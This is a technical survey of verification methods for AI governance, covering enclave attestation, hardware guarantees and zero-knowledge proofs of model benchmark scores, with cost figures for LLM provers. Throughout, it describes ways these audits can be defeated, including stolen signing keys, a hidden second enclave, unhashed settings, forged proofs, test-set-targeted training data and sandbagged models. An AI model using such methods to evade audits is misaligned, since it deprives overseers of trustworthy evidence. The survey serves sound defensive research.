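*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, June 2026) assesses enclaves as a tool for enforcing AI rules. Gloria Z wrote it as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, but the essay carries a note that it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. It considers the hardest case, a treaty between states that distrust one another, in which the inspected party holds the chips and may have influence over the company that made them.

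She writes that physical attacks would be relatively easy in that setting, but she worries most about where the keys come from. Anyone who can get a key from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, or persuade one of them to certify a new key, could sign a report for any software without touching a server. She thinks states would probably refuse to rely only on manufacturers based in one country. An auditor could visit the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

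She also describes problems that can arise even when no key is stolen and the manufacturer is honest. An attestation may not cover everything that affects how the software behaves. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which warned about settings that change behaviour without changing the hash in the report. She thinks gaps like this are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. An attestation also describes only one enclave, and the operator can run a different model in a second enclave on the same machine. By her rough calculation, an operator who hid 1 percent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform $10^{24}$ operations in about 100 days, reaching the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

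She is still optimistic. Companies already sell private AI services built on enclaves, and the same checks that reassure their customers could reassure an auditor. She calls the security problems "numerous and fixable" and cites OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish security chip designs, as evidence that hardware can become open to inspection.

The sceptical replies to the essay were mostly political. One reader warned that governments could easily move from monitoring that preserves privacy to monitoring that does not. Another noted that companies had used this technology for decades to enforce copy protection against computer owners. These objections may determine whether the public would accept compulsory enclaves, but they have no bearing on whether a signature is genuine. A more favourable reader thought that open designs mattered less than the essay suggested, since a law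 could require manufacturers to show their designs to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. The same reader expected Linux to be harder to audit than the chip because it is far more complex.

Her case for relying on commercial demand has a weakness that she partly concedes. A company gains little by making its product resist a hostile state, since its customers rarely need that protection. Companies may well produce good attestation software and convenient tools for auditors, but they have less reason to produce chips that resist tampering by their owners.

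### Tying a signature to a building

A verifier can reduce the danger by accepting signatures only from specific chips in a building controlled by someone trustworthy. Ordinary attestation does not show where a chip is. The engineer from Ritual describes running the firmware that Google publishes for its confidential machines in a basement. The attestation would look just like one from Google's data centre, because Google does not sign either one. Amazon and Microsoft do sign statements that an enclave is running in their cloud, and Google was reportedly working on something similar when the engineer wrote.

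Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular chip. A small hosting company could use it as easily as a large one, but the necessary tools had not yet been released, and AMD had announced no equivalent. An alliance called Proof of Cloud instead sends human witnesses to confirm which provider holds which machine. It also plans an automated check based on the method in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). For now, the witnesses must verify each processor separately, which would be slow for a large data centre but manageable for the few machines that an audit needs.

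An endorsement only identifies who controls the chip, so it does little to reassure a regulator if the signer is the developer. The regulator would need either a neutral data centre or regular inspections of the developer's own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as deployable now, unlike most of the 20 mechanisms in the study. However, inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

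A neutral data centre requires more from the developer, which has to upload its weights to machines that someone else controls. If the enclave there fails, the developer loses its most valuable asset. Developers may still accept this, because some customers already want closed models to run on their own premises. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) presents enclaves as a way for companies to meet that demand while keeping control of their weights.

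Even a well-guarded neutral site is subject to the law of its host country. A government could secretly order the cloud company to hand over data and the chip maker to hand over keys, which together would defeat the enclave. The engineer from Ritual raises this possibility but calls the part about chip makers speculative, because it assumes they keep copies of the keys.

### Tamper evidence and revocation

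Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. Against companies and non-state groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. States can defeat almost any protection, so against them the aim is to ensure that an attack leaves evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspections and records to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Ansari adds that attacks on individual chips do not scale, since even a state could hardly open and alter thousands of them.

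That last point holds for rules that apply to every chip in a data centre, such as a limit on computing power. It is much weaker for attestation, where one stolen key may be enough to sign any number of false reports. The verifier would therefore have to accept signatures only from chips covered by seals and inspections. The inspections would also have to take place before any decision that relies on those signatures, such as releasing a model, because finding tampering afterwards would not undo the decision.

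Once someone discovers that a key has been stolen, the remedy is to revoke it, which means telling all verifiers to stop accepting it. Under the new endorsement scheme for Intel's chips, a factory reset also gives the chip a new identity and invalidates the operator's old endorsement, so verifiers who check current endorsements will reject forgeries made under the old identity. It is hard to know when to take these steps, because a forged report looks the same as an honest one. A new identity is also little help if the thief still has the machine and can extract the next key, so revocation works better after a break-in by an outsider than against an owner who cheats.

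Revoking a key also casts doubt on reports already signed with it. If a verifier learns that a key was stolen at an unknown date, it can no longer be sure of any report signed with that key, including genuine ones. A transparency log shows when each report appeared but not when the theft took place, so auditors would have to repeat every audit that relied on the key.

### Running the same audit on several chips

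Repeating an audit on different manufacturers' chips protects the score at the expense of the secrets, and a small calculation shows how steep the trade is. Suppose there are $n$ sites, each compromised with probability $p$ independently of the others, and the verifier accepts a score only if all the sites report it. Then

$$P(\text{false score accepted}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{secrets leak}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

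With $p = 0.1$, going from one site to three cuts the chance of a false score from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but raises the chance of a leak from 10 percent to about 27 percent. An evaluator that can easily rewrite its test might accept this trade-off, but a developer whose weights could leak probably would not. Multi-party computation would avoid the trade-off by splitting the secrets between sites, but it is still far too slow for a long test.

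The formula also overstates the method's reliability, because it assumes that the sites fail independently. A developer that owned all three sites could compromise them all, and TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD chips. Having different owners therefore matters at least as much as using different brands of chip.

The verifier also has to decide what counts as agreement. Even without cheating, runs of one model can differ by a few points, as they did in the Cambridge experiment. Cheating can go undetected if the rule allows for such differences, but without that margin, honest sites will often appear to disagree. Fixing the random choices in advance would narrow the margin.

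### Models that need many GPUs

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that most of this literature discusses, has 80 gigabytes of memory in its standard version, so the weights alone would require 13 H100s. If an enclave can protect only one GPU, it cannot run the models that regulators care about most.

When a model runs on a group of GPUs, each GPU has its own key and attestation. A startup program in the CPU's enclave collects these attestations and adds them to the report, as Gloria Z describes. The CPU and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. The links between the GPUs, and between servers if the model needs more than one, also need protection. The verifier has to check every GPU, since one unprotected GPU would expose its share of the weights and could alter the answers.

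Published accounts disagree about how much of this is possible. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that protected GPUs could not yet work together, but that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would. A year later Ansari still gave this as the central limitation but cited the 2025 report for it, so the later statement is not evidence about the chips on sale in 2026.

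More recent evidence suggests that confidential computing for large models is still being developed. In May 2025 Google announced confidential cluster nodes with H100s for training and running models, and Apple's 2026 expansion used Nvidia GPUs in protected mode for a mass-market service. Neither shows that a single very large model can run across many protected GPUs. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their live services. They still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production, with unsolved problems in managing keys at scale and monitoring software that nobody is allowed to look inside. They also note the lack of a common standard for checking attestations from different makers' chips, which matters when one report has to cover both an AMD processor and Nvidia GPUs. Published audit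 protocols have mostly used small models on ordinary processors, and Gloria Z notes that they still need testing on frontier models.

### Hardware built for distrustful owners

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware because existing chips were not designed to provide reliable evidence about owners who might want to falsify it. Their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), seals one or more AI chips in an enclosure with all their memory and a second "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chips passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, record it and sign claims about it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. The owner could still break the device, but should not be left with a key that could sign false reports.

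The guarantee processors could also communicate securely with one another, so a large group of devices could jointly support a claim about a model that spans all of them. The whole security design would be open source, and all parties would monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors. These measures respond to the objection that users of an ordinary enclave must trust the manufacturer about its keys, but they require rival states to agree on who may monitor the factory.

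No such device exists yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that comparable on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. A programme of audits would need far fewer devices than a treaty covering all large data centres, so it could start sooner. Ansari also warns that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the AI chip.

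A cryptographic proof of a score would not require trusting any chip, but neither a proof nor a FlexHEG can ensure that the score reflects the model's full ability. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their hardware might verify that nobody trained the model to underperform, but they expect this to be very difficult without revealing how the developer trained it.

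## A benchmark score proved in zero knowledge

A developer can attach a mathematical proof to a score, so readers don't have to trust a chip or the people who guard it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first practical system that does this for any type of model. Proofs of accuracy already existed for narrower cases. Peng and colleagues describe a 2020 scheme for decision trees, and *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* presented the first zk-SNARK for a full-resolution image classifier and a protocol for verifying a model's accuracy. South and colleagues added a general tool, ezkl, made by a company where some of them work. They also worked out how a provider could publish a proved score and later connect it to a live service.

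### From commitment to certified score

The system is meant to detect a provider that advertises a score none of its models has reached, or that secretly serves a cheaper model than the one that reached the score.

The provider first exports its model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. The ezkl tool converts the file into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the model's computation is correct. A setup step then produces two keys. The provider uses the large proving key to make proofs, which anyone else can check with only the verification key, a file of a few kilobytes.

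Next the provider runs the model on a public test set in the ordinary way and records each input $x_i$ and output $y_i$. For each pair it computes a proof $\pi_i$ that weights with the hash $H(W)$ turn $x_i$ into $y_i$. The hash is the commitment and must be the same in every proof. Since the correct answers are public too, anyone who has the proofs can check them, compare the outputs with the answers and compute the score.

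Such a bundle reveals every output, and a rival could train a copy of the model on them. South and colleagues therefore propose an alternative, in which the provider makes one further proof that all the others are valid and that they add up to the stated score. Readers then see only the score, so they can no longer use the outputs to calculate figures that the provider chose not to report. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. Losing access to such figures is serious for an outside checker, since the provider decides which average to reveal. Someone also has to audit the code that calculates that average.

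A user who later receives an answer $y^*$ to a question $x^*$ can challenge the provider to prove that the same committed weights produce it. The provider can reply at once and supply the proof afterwards, either for every answer or only for those that someone challenges. Challenges are expensive, so South and colleagues suggest rewarding users who expose a cheat. If each challenge costs a user $c$ and a fraction $q$ of the answers came from the wrong model, a reward of $c/q$ per exposed cheat would let the user break even on average.

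South and colleagues concede that a late proof gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It shows that the provider has a model with hash $H(W)$ that can turn $x^*$ into $y^*$, but not that the provider used that model at the time. This hardly matters for a classifier, because a cheaper model that gives the same label has done no harm. It matters more for a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, because two models can produce the same sentence, and the cheaper one may produce bad sentences far more often.

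### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues ran their experiments on CPUs, using machines with about a terabyte of memory. Besides the models below, they tested a support vector machine, which took 0.3 seconds to prove, and a random forest, which took 2.9 seconds.

| Model | Parameters | Equations in the circuit | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
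| Linear regression | 30 | 62 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.7 MB |
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 2,016,600 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 9,398,900 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

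Checking a proof takes little computation in every case, and the proofs are at most 1.9 megabytes. Generating them uses nearly all of the computing resources, and South and colleagues found that the main limit was the size of the proving key, which has to fit in memory.

The nanoGPT in the table follows the design of GPT-2 but has about a five-hundredth as many parameters as the smallest version. One proof covers one token and takes 46 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues used a sample of 500 questions for each of their benchmarks. A multiple-choice test of that size needs one token per question, so the proofs would take about 16 days. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, requires the model to write whole programs. At 100 tokens per program, the proofs would take nearly a year and a half. The proofs are independent, so many machines could share the work, but each would need room for the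 219-gigabyte key. Provers designed for language models have since become much faster.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to proving time. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, yet nanoGPT's proof took almost 20 times as long, because proving time depends on how many operations the model performs and a transformer uses each weight many times. South and colleagues say that proving time grows roughly linearly with the number of equations. Elsewhere in the paper they call the growth sublinear, and they predict on that basis that proofs for large models will become commercially viable. Their measurements give little support to sublinear growth, since nanoGPT took almost 20 times as long as the image generator with fewer than five times as many equations. Part of the gap arises because the system rounds the size of each circuit up to a power of two, which makes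 nanoGPT's circuit eight times as large as the generator's, but more than a factor of two remains unexplained.

### Turning a model into equations

Neural networks calculate with decimal numbers, but most proof systems use a finite field. The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is prime, and larger results wrap round. With $p = 11$, $7 + 6 = 2$. Real systems use far larger primes, often about 254 bits long, so that the numbers in a model never come close to wrapping.

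To fit a decimal into the field, the prover multiplies it by a scaling factor and rounds. With a factor of 1,000, the weight 0.731 becomes 731 and the input 2.5 becomes 2,500. Their product is 1,827,500, but its scaling factor is now 1,000,000, and after a few more layers the numbers would become too large. The prover therefore divides by 1,000, which gives 1,827 and a remainder of 500, and proves that

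$$1{,}827{,}500 = 1{,}000 \times 1{,}827 + 500 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le 500 < 1{,}000.$$

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a system for proving that a classifier is robust. If the programmer left out the condition on the remainder, a dishonest prover could replace 1,827 with 5,000 and balance the equation with a remainder of −3,172,500, which is a valid element of the field. The proof would then pass verification even though the result was false.

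### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by vectors of inputs. The ezkl tool checks these products one multiplication at a time. For the row $(1,2)$ and the input $(5,6)$ it records the running totals 0, 5 and 17, and adds an equation for each step. Zhong and colleagues use a faster protocol that tests a whole product at once with random numbers. The idea behind it works even in a tiny case. Let

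$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=Wx=\begin{pmatrix}17\\39\end{pmatrix}.$$

The prover claims that the output is $(17,39)$. The verifier draws a random vector, say $r=(2,7)$, and uses it to combine the two outputs into one number:

$$r\cdot y = 2\cdot 17+7\cdot 39 = 307.$$

If the claim is true, combining the rows of $W$ in the same proportions and then multiplying the result by $x$ must give the same number. Here $rW = (2\cdot1+7\cdot3,\; 2\cdot2+7\cdot4) = (23,32)$, and $23\cdot5+32\cdot6 = 307$. If the prover had claimed $(17,40)$, the first calculation would have given 314, and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

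A false output passes by chance only if $r\cdot d=0$, where $d$ is the difference between the false output and the true one. At least one entry of $d$, say $d_i$, is not zero. For any values of the other entries of $r$, exactly one value of $r_i$ makes the sum zero, so the chance of passing is $1/p$. That is 1 in 11 in the field with 11 elements, but about 1 in $10^{76}$ with a 254-bit prime.

The test saves the most computation when $x$ is a matrix. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while checking the result against a random vector takes about three million.

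This check works only if the prover commits to its answer before it learns $r$. A prover that knew in advance that $r$ would be $(2,7)$ could claim $(24,37)$, which is wrong in both places, and still pass, because $2\cdot24+7\cdot37$ is also 307. In a live exchange, the verifier waits for the commitment before it sends $r$. A published proof has to work without a live verifier, so the prover derives $r$ by hashing its commitments and everything else it has sent, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Changing the answer then changes $r$ in a way the prover cannot control. The method assumes that a hash can safely replace a random draw, and research in 2025 called that assumption into question for some proof systems.

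### Getting the answer without seeing the weights

The verifier in the example needed $rW\cdot x$, but it isn't allowed to see $W$. It can get this number using a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden values. Suppose the prover has published one commitment for each row, $C_1$ for $(1,2)$ and $C_2$ for $(3,4)$. Anyone can then calculate $2C_1+7C_2$, which is a valid commitment to $2(1,2)+7(3,4)=(23,32)$. The verifier now has a commitment to the combined row without knowing its contents.

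The prover still has to show that this hidden row, call it $u$, satisfies $u\cdot x=307$. It can't just reveal $u$, because after two such tests the verifier could solve for all four weights. So it hides $u$ behind a random mask:

1. The prover picks a random vector $m$, say $(10,3)$, commits to it and announces $m\cdot x = 68$.
2. The verifier replies with a random number $c$, say 4.
3. The prover sends $z = cu+m = (102,131)$.
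4. The verifier confirms that $z$ agrees with the commitments to $u$ and $m$, and that $z\cdot x = 1{,}296 = 4\cdot307+68$.

The vector $z$ reveals nothing about $u$, because $m$ was random and the verifier never sees it. A prover falsely claiming 314 would have had to announce 40 instead of 68 in the first step, and it could have known to do that only by guessing $c$.

Hyrax, the commitment scheme that Zhong and colleagues use, applies the same method to polynomials. The prover encodes a matrix of weights as a polynomial $f$ and commits to it. Later it can prove that $f(a)=b$ at any point $a$ the verifier chooses, without revealing the rest of $f$. Two different polynomials of degree $n$ agree at no more than $n$ points, so in a very large field, checking one random point will almost certainly expose a false polynomial. The protocol for matrix products reduces the check of each product to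 a few of these evaluation proofs. The prover also keeps the outputs of the network's inner layers hidden behind commitments, since enough of those outputs would reveal the weights.

South and colleagues use a different polynomial commitment, KZG, which requires public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. ezkl takes its parameters from a public ceremony in which many people contributed randomness in turn. The parameters are safe as long as at least one contributor destroyed their share. Most people would find this at least as easy to believe as a chip maker's promise about its keys, but they still have to trust that it happened.

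Some steps of a network cannot be computed with only sums and products. Softmax, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, replaces each score $z_i$ with $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Both sides can build a public table that lists $e^z$ for every rounded value of $z$. The prover then shows that each pair $(z, e^z)$ it used is in the table, without revealing which row. A table for 14-bit numbers has 16,384 rows. The prover can handle the division with a remainder, as it did when rescaling. Lookup tables also work for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

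### One test set or every input

A proved score covers a finite test set. Some claims cover infinitely many inputs, such as the claim that no slight change to a certain image would alter its label. A developer can sometimes find a finite argument that covers all these inputs, then prove in zero knowledge that the argument holds for its hidden weights.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, apply this approach to fairness. Suppose a bank turns down a loan application with details $x^*$. Along with the decision the customer receives a distance $\epsilon$ and a proof that

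$$\lVert x_{\setminus S}-x^*_{\setminus S}\rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(x^*),$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ stands for an applicant's details without sensitive ones such as sex. Anyone whose other details were within $\epsilon$ of this customer's would have received the same decision, whatever their sex.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and acts as a linear function within each. Starting from the customer's own region, the bank searches outwards for the nearest boundary at which the decision changes, and it proves that each step of the search was correct. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which limits the method to toy models. The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers, the largest with 8 and 2 neurons, and each certificate took about 1.17 minutes on a German credit dataset.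 Each certificate also covers only the inputs around a single customer's data.

Zhong and colleagues avoid the search. For an image $x_0$ with the label $c$, they want to prove that a rival label $t$ never scores higher when each pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$:

$$f_t(x)\le f_c(x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ with } \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

Their method bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. For example, if the input $z$ to a ReLU neuron can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, its output is 0 at one end and 3 at the other, and the line $0.75(z+1)$ passes through both points. ReLU is convex, so it cannot rise above the line between these points, and the prover can confirm the bound over the whole range by checking only the two ends. For smoother functions such as the sigmoid, Zhong and colleagues show that four points are enough.

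The prover chains such lines through the layers to get a linear function of the pixels that is an upper bound on the rival label's score minus the winner's. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, so finding its maximum takes one more calculation. If that maximum is negative, no image in the box receives the rival label.

For networks with 2.9 million parameters that read handwritten digits, proofs took about four to six minutes to generate on one processor core and 10 to 14 seconds to check. Zhong and colleagues measured these times with versions of the underlying protocols that do not yet hide the weights, but they expect full secrecy to multiply the proving time by only a small constant. They tried to prove only cases that the ordinary, non-private method had already certified. That method cannot confirm every true claim, so a network without a certificate is not necessarily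 fragile.

These proofs cover unlimited numbers of inputs, but all of those inputs lie close to one example. Robustness certificates for 100 images cover only 100 small neighbourhoods of the input space. Han's undergraduate thesis, *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (2025), replaces exact certification with tests at points that the developer provably did not choose. This takes less computation but can miss a rare failure, as a benchmark can. Fairness and robustness are also unusually well suited to formal proof, because "similar inputs get the same label" is easy to write as a formula, whereas a refusal to help with dangerous requests is not.

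Fairness between groups is closer to a benchmark score because it is a statistic about a set of decisions. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lets a company prove, for instance, that the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than a public threshold. If a bank approves 620 of 1,000 men and 580 of 1,000 women, the gap is 4 percentage points, which passes a threshold of 5 points. A model could pass this test and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently, which a FairProof certificate could reveal.

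The company may choose the data for the initial proof, so a dishonest one could pick data that makes its model look fair. OATH therefore repeats the measurement on real customers' queries. Each customer sends the auditor a hash of their query, the answer and some random numbers agreed with the company. The company later proves that the fairness gap was small across all the queries and that the certified model gave the recorded answers in a random sample of them. The shared random numbers also solve a problem that South and colleagues left for models that answer partly at random.

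For a network with 42.5 million parameters, OATH took an average of 9.7 seconds per query, after the customer had already received an answer. The exchange with the customer took about a quarter of a second, compared with nearly four minutes for FairProof on a model with 130 parameters. However, OATH has to assume that customers report their details truthfully, that nobody invents fake customers and that the auditor and the company do not collude. A third system, *FairZK* (2025), needs no test set. It derives a limit on unfairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, and it produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhong and colleagues consider the guarantees of both systems weaker than their own.

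### What the developer still controls

South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on one benchmark, prove the score honestly and serve the same model, even though it might be poor at everything else. A proof also does not show how many other benchmarks the developer tried first.

Luck and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack. A developer who knows the test set can fabricate training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit but fails elsewhere. In one case, accuracy was above 99 percent on the audit data and below 30 percent on new data of the same kind. A standard statistical comparison of the training and audit data did not reveal the fraud. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published schemes for certifying models to be at least partly vulnerable. FairProof and OATH were among the three they considered safe, although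 two people who worked on OATH also worked on this study. The attack fails if the auditor picks fresh test items after the developer has committed to its weights.

Fresh test items help only once, because the prover has to read them to construct the proof. South and colleagues suggest that a developer could also prove scores on its own private benchmark and publish only a hash of the data. These proofs could show that successive models improved on the same test, but outsiders would not know what the test measured.

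The rounding can shift a model's outputs by a few percent, according to South and colleagues, who advise providers to adjust the settings on the test set until the rounded model performs well, before spending money on proofs. This is sensible engineering, but it also lets a provider choose whichever rounding scores best. If the live service runs the original weights at full precision, the certified score belongs to a slightly different model, as in the Cambridge design, where the audit covered a quantized copy. Rounding also affects proofs that cover every input. Zhong and colleagues prove that a rounded set of calculations satisfies their conditions, but can show only by experiment that the original network is robust too. In their tests, rounding shifted the results by less than 1 percent in most ReLU networks but by about 6 percent in a network that used tanh, a smoother function. They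 mention a rival system, Azkaban, that accounts for rounding rigorously but takes longer to produce its proofs.

These proofs hide the model's weights but usually not its design. An ezkl circuit reveals the general architecture, and Zhong and colleagues publish the number and size of the layers. A bank may not mind, but a leading AI developer may consider those details nearly as sensitive as the weights. Zhong and colleagues note that a developer could disguise the dimensions by adding dummy layers and weights, though the prover would then have to process those too.

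## What zero-knowledge proofs cost for large language models

The developer runs a forward pass, in which the model reads a text and scores the possible next tokens at each position, and then proves that the committed weights produced the result. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to do this for one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. By late 2026, the fastest published systems could do it at roughly 20 milliseconds per token for models about 100,000 times that size, though not all of them hide the weights.

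Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares provers by the quantity

$$\frac{\text{proving time}}{\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}}$$

in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. By this measure the nanoGPT proof cost about 11 billion picoseconds, counting only the one token it covered. Some models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for these Solberg counts only the parameters in use.

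zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, brought the cost down to 30.2 picoseconds. It proved a forward pass of Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU. It hides the weights, and its proofs take up less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds without a GPU. Solberg does not convert that figure because the number of tokens is not stated. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, infer from the matrix sizes that it was 32, which would put the cost at about 5,500 picoseconds on an ordinary processor.

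### The systems of late 2026

Sable, which Solberg built at the company MoonMath.ai, proved 4,096 tokens of the open model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. Its proving time is 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token, depending on the number and length of the sequences in a proof. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM's, partly because the newer GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100 and a higher clock speed. The two systems' proofs also offer different guarantees, because Sable is not yet zero-knowledge.

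Sable encodes the weights at twice their original size, and each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded values, which the verifier checks against the commitment. Any half of the encoded values is enough to reconstruct the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client recover every weight, and therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. A single audit might need only about a hundred proofs, but the proofs also reveal values from inside the computation, and Solberg does not claim secrecy for any number of proofs, however small.

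Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg, whose system competes with it, reports that FlashProve proved inference on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 401 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. A batch of 24 prompts, each 1,024 tokens long, took 223 seconds on one H100, or 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token. Much of that speed comes from batching. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name, gives 58.8 seconds for a single prompt, or 3.6 picoseconds per active parameter per token, plus about 21 seconds for verification.

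A FlashProve proof normally covers one token, the model's top choice after the prompt, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting covers every token of a longer reply, but by a looser standard than being the top choice. The hidden commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. With 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which a popular service could reach in days. The developer would then need a new commitment, which took 39 minutes to make for this model.

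DeepProve proves whole generated replies from small models. Xia and colleagues, who list it among zero-knowledge systems, report peak rates of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3 270M on ordinary servers, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds. They also list a vendor's blog post, which was not peer-reviewed, reporting that a system called Attestable proves 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. If every parameter is active for each token, that is about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token, close to Sable's figure.

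*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and uses commitments to link one layer's output to the next layer's input, so several machines can share the work. The system hides the weights, and its proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. However, Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and GPT-2's width is 768. The proving time for GPT-2, about 14 minutes if the layers are proved one after another, is a projection that assumes a GPU. It also relies on the feed-forward part of a layer taking 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, even though its weights increase 144-fold. Wang explains that the circuit has a fixed size and smaller models leave some of its rows unused. But with 131,072 rows, each row would have to account for about 36 weights at full width, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

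| System | Parameters used per token | Hardware | Tokens | Proving | Verification | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | – | 30.2 | Yes |
| zkGPT | 0.124 billion | 16-core CPU | 32 (inferred) | 21.8 s | – | 5,500 | Yes |
| DeepProve | 0.124 billion | CPU server | Whole reply | 0.34 s per token | 1–3.7 s | 2,800 | Listed as such |
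| NanoZK | One layer, width 128 | CPU | – | 94 s | 1.7 s (attention only) | – | Yes |
| FlashProve, single prompt | 16 billion | H100 | 1,024 | 58.8 s | 21 s | 3.6 | Yes |
| FlashProve, batch | 16 billion | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | – | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 19 s | 0.69 | No |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 27 s | 0.48 | No |
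| Sable | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | 40 s | 0.75 | No |
| Sable, mixture of experts | 3.3 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 20 s | 6.27 | No |

### Proving a whole benchmark

Consider a benchmark of 500 questions at about 1,000 tokens each, including instructions and worked examples. At zkLLM's rate for its 13-billion-parameter model, the 500,000 tokens would take

$$30.2\times10^{-12}\times13\times10^{9}\times500{,}000\approx196{,}000\text{ seconds},$$

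or 2.3 days. Sable would need between 2.1 and 3.4 hours for a model two and a half times as large. At the price Solberg quotes for the GPU, $2.50 an hour, the proofs would cost between $5 and $9.

This calculation assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which stops being true for long texts. Sable took 57 percent longer to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens than four sequences of 4,096, and it ran out of GPU memory in a test with 32,000 tokens.

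Although a model writes its reply one token at a time, the prover can wait until the reply is complete, run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, and show that each token was the right choice at its position. Solberg found that the work required depends almost entirely on the total length of the prompt and reply, however it is divided between them. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to handle only because they write so much.

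Proving an agent's outputs takes more computation when it uses tools, because the tool results come from outside the model. Sable proves that a reply follows from a prompt, so each time a tool returns something, the next step needs a new proof with the whole history as its prompt. An agent that takes 20 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each would end with a history of 20,000 tokens, but the proofs would have to cover 210,000 in total. They also would not show whether the tool's output was genuine.

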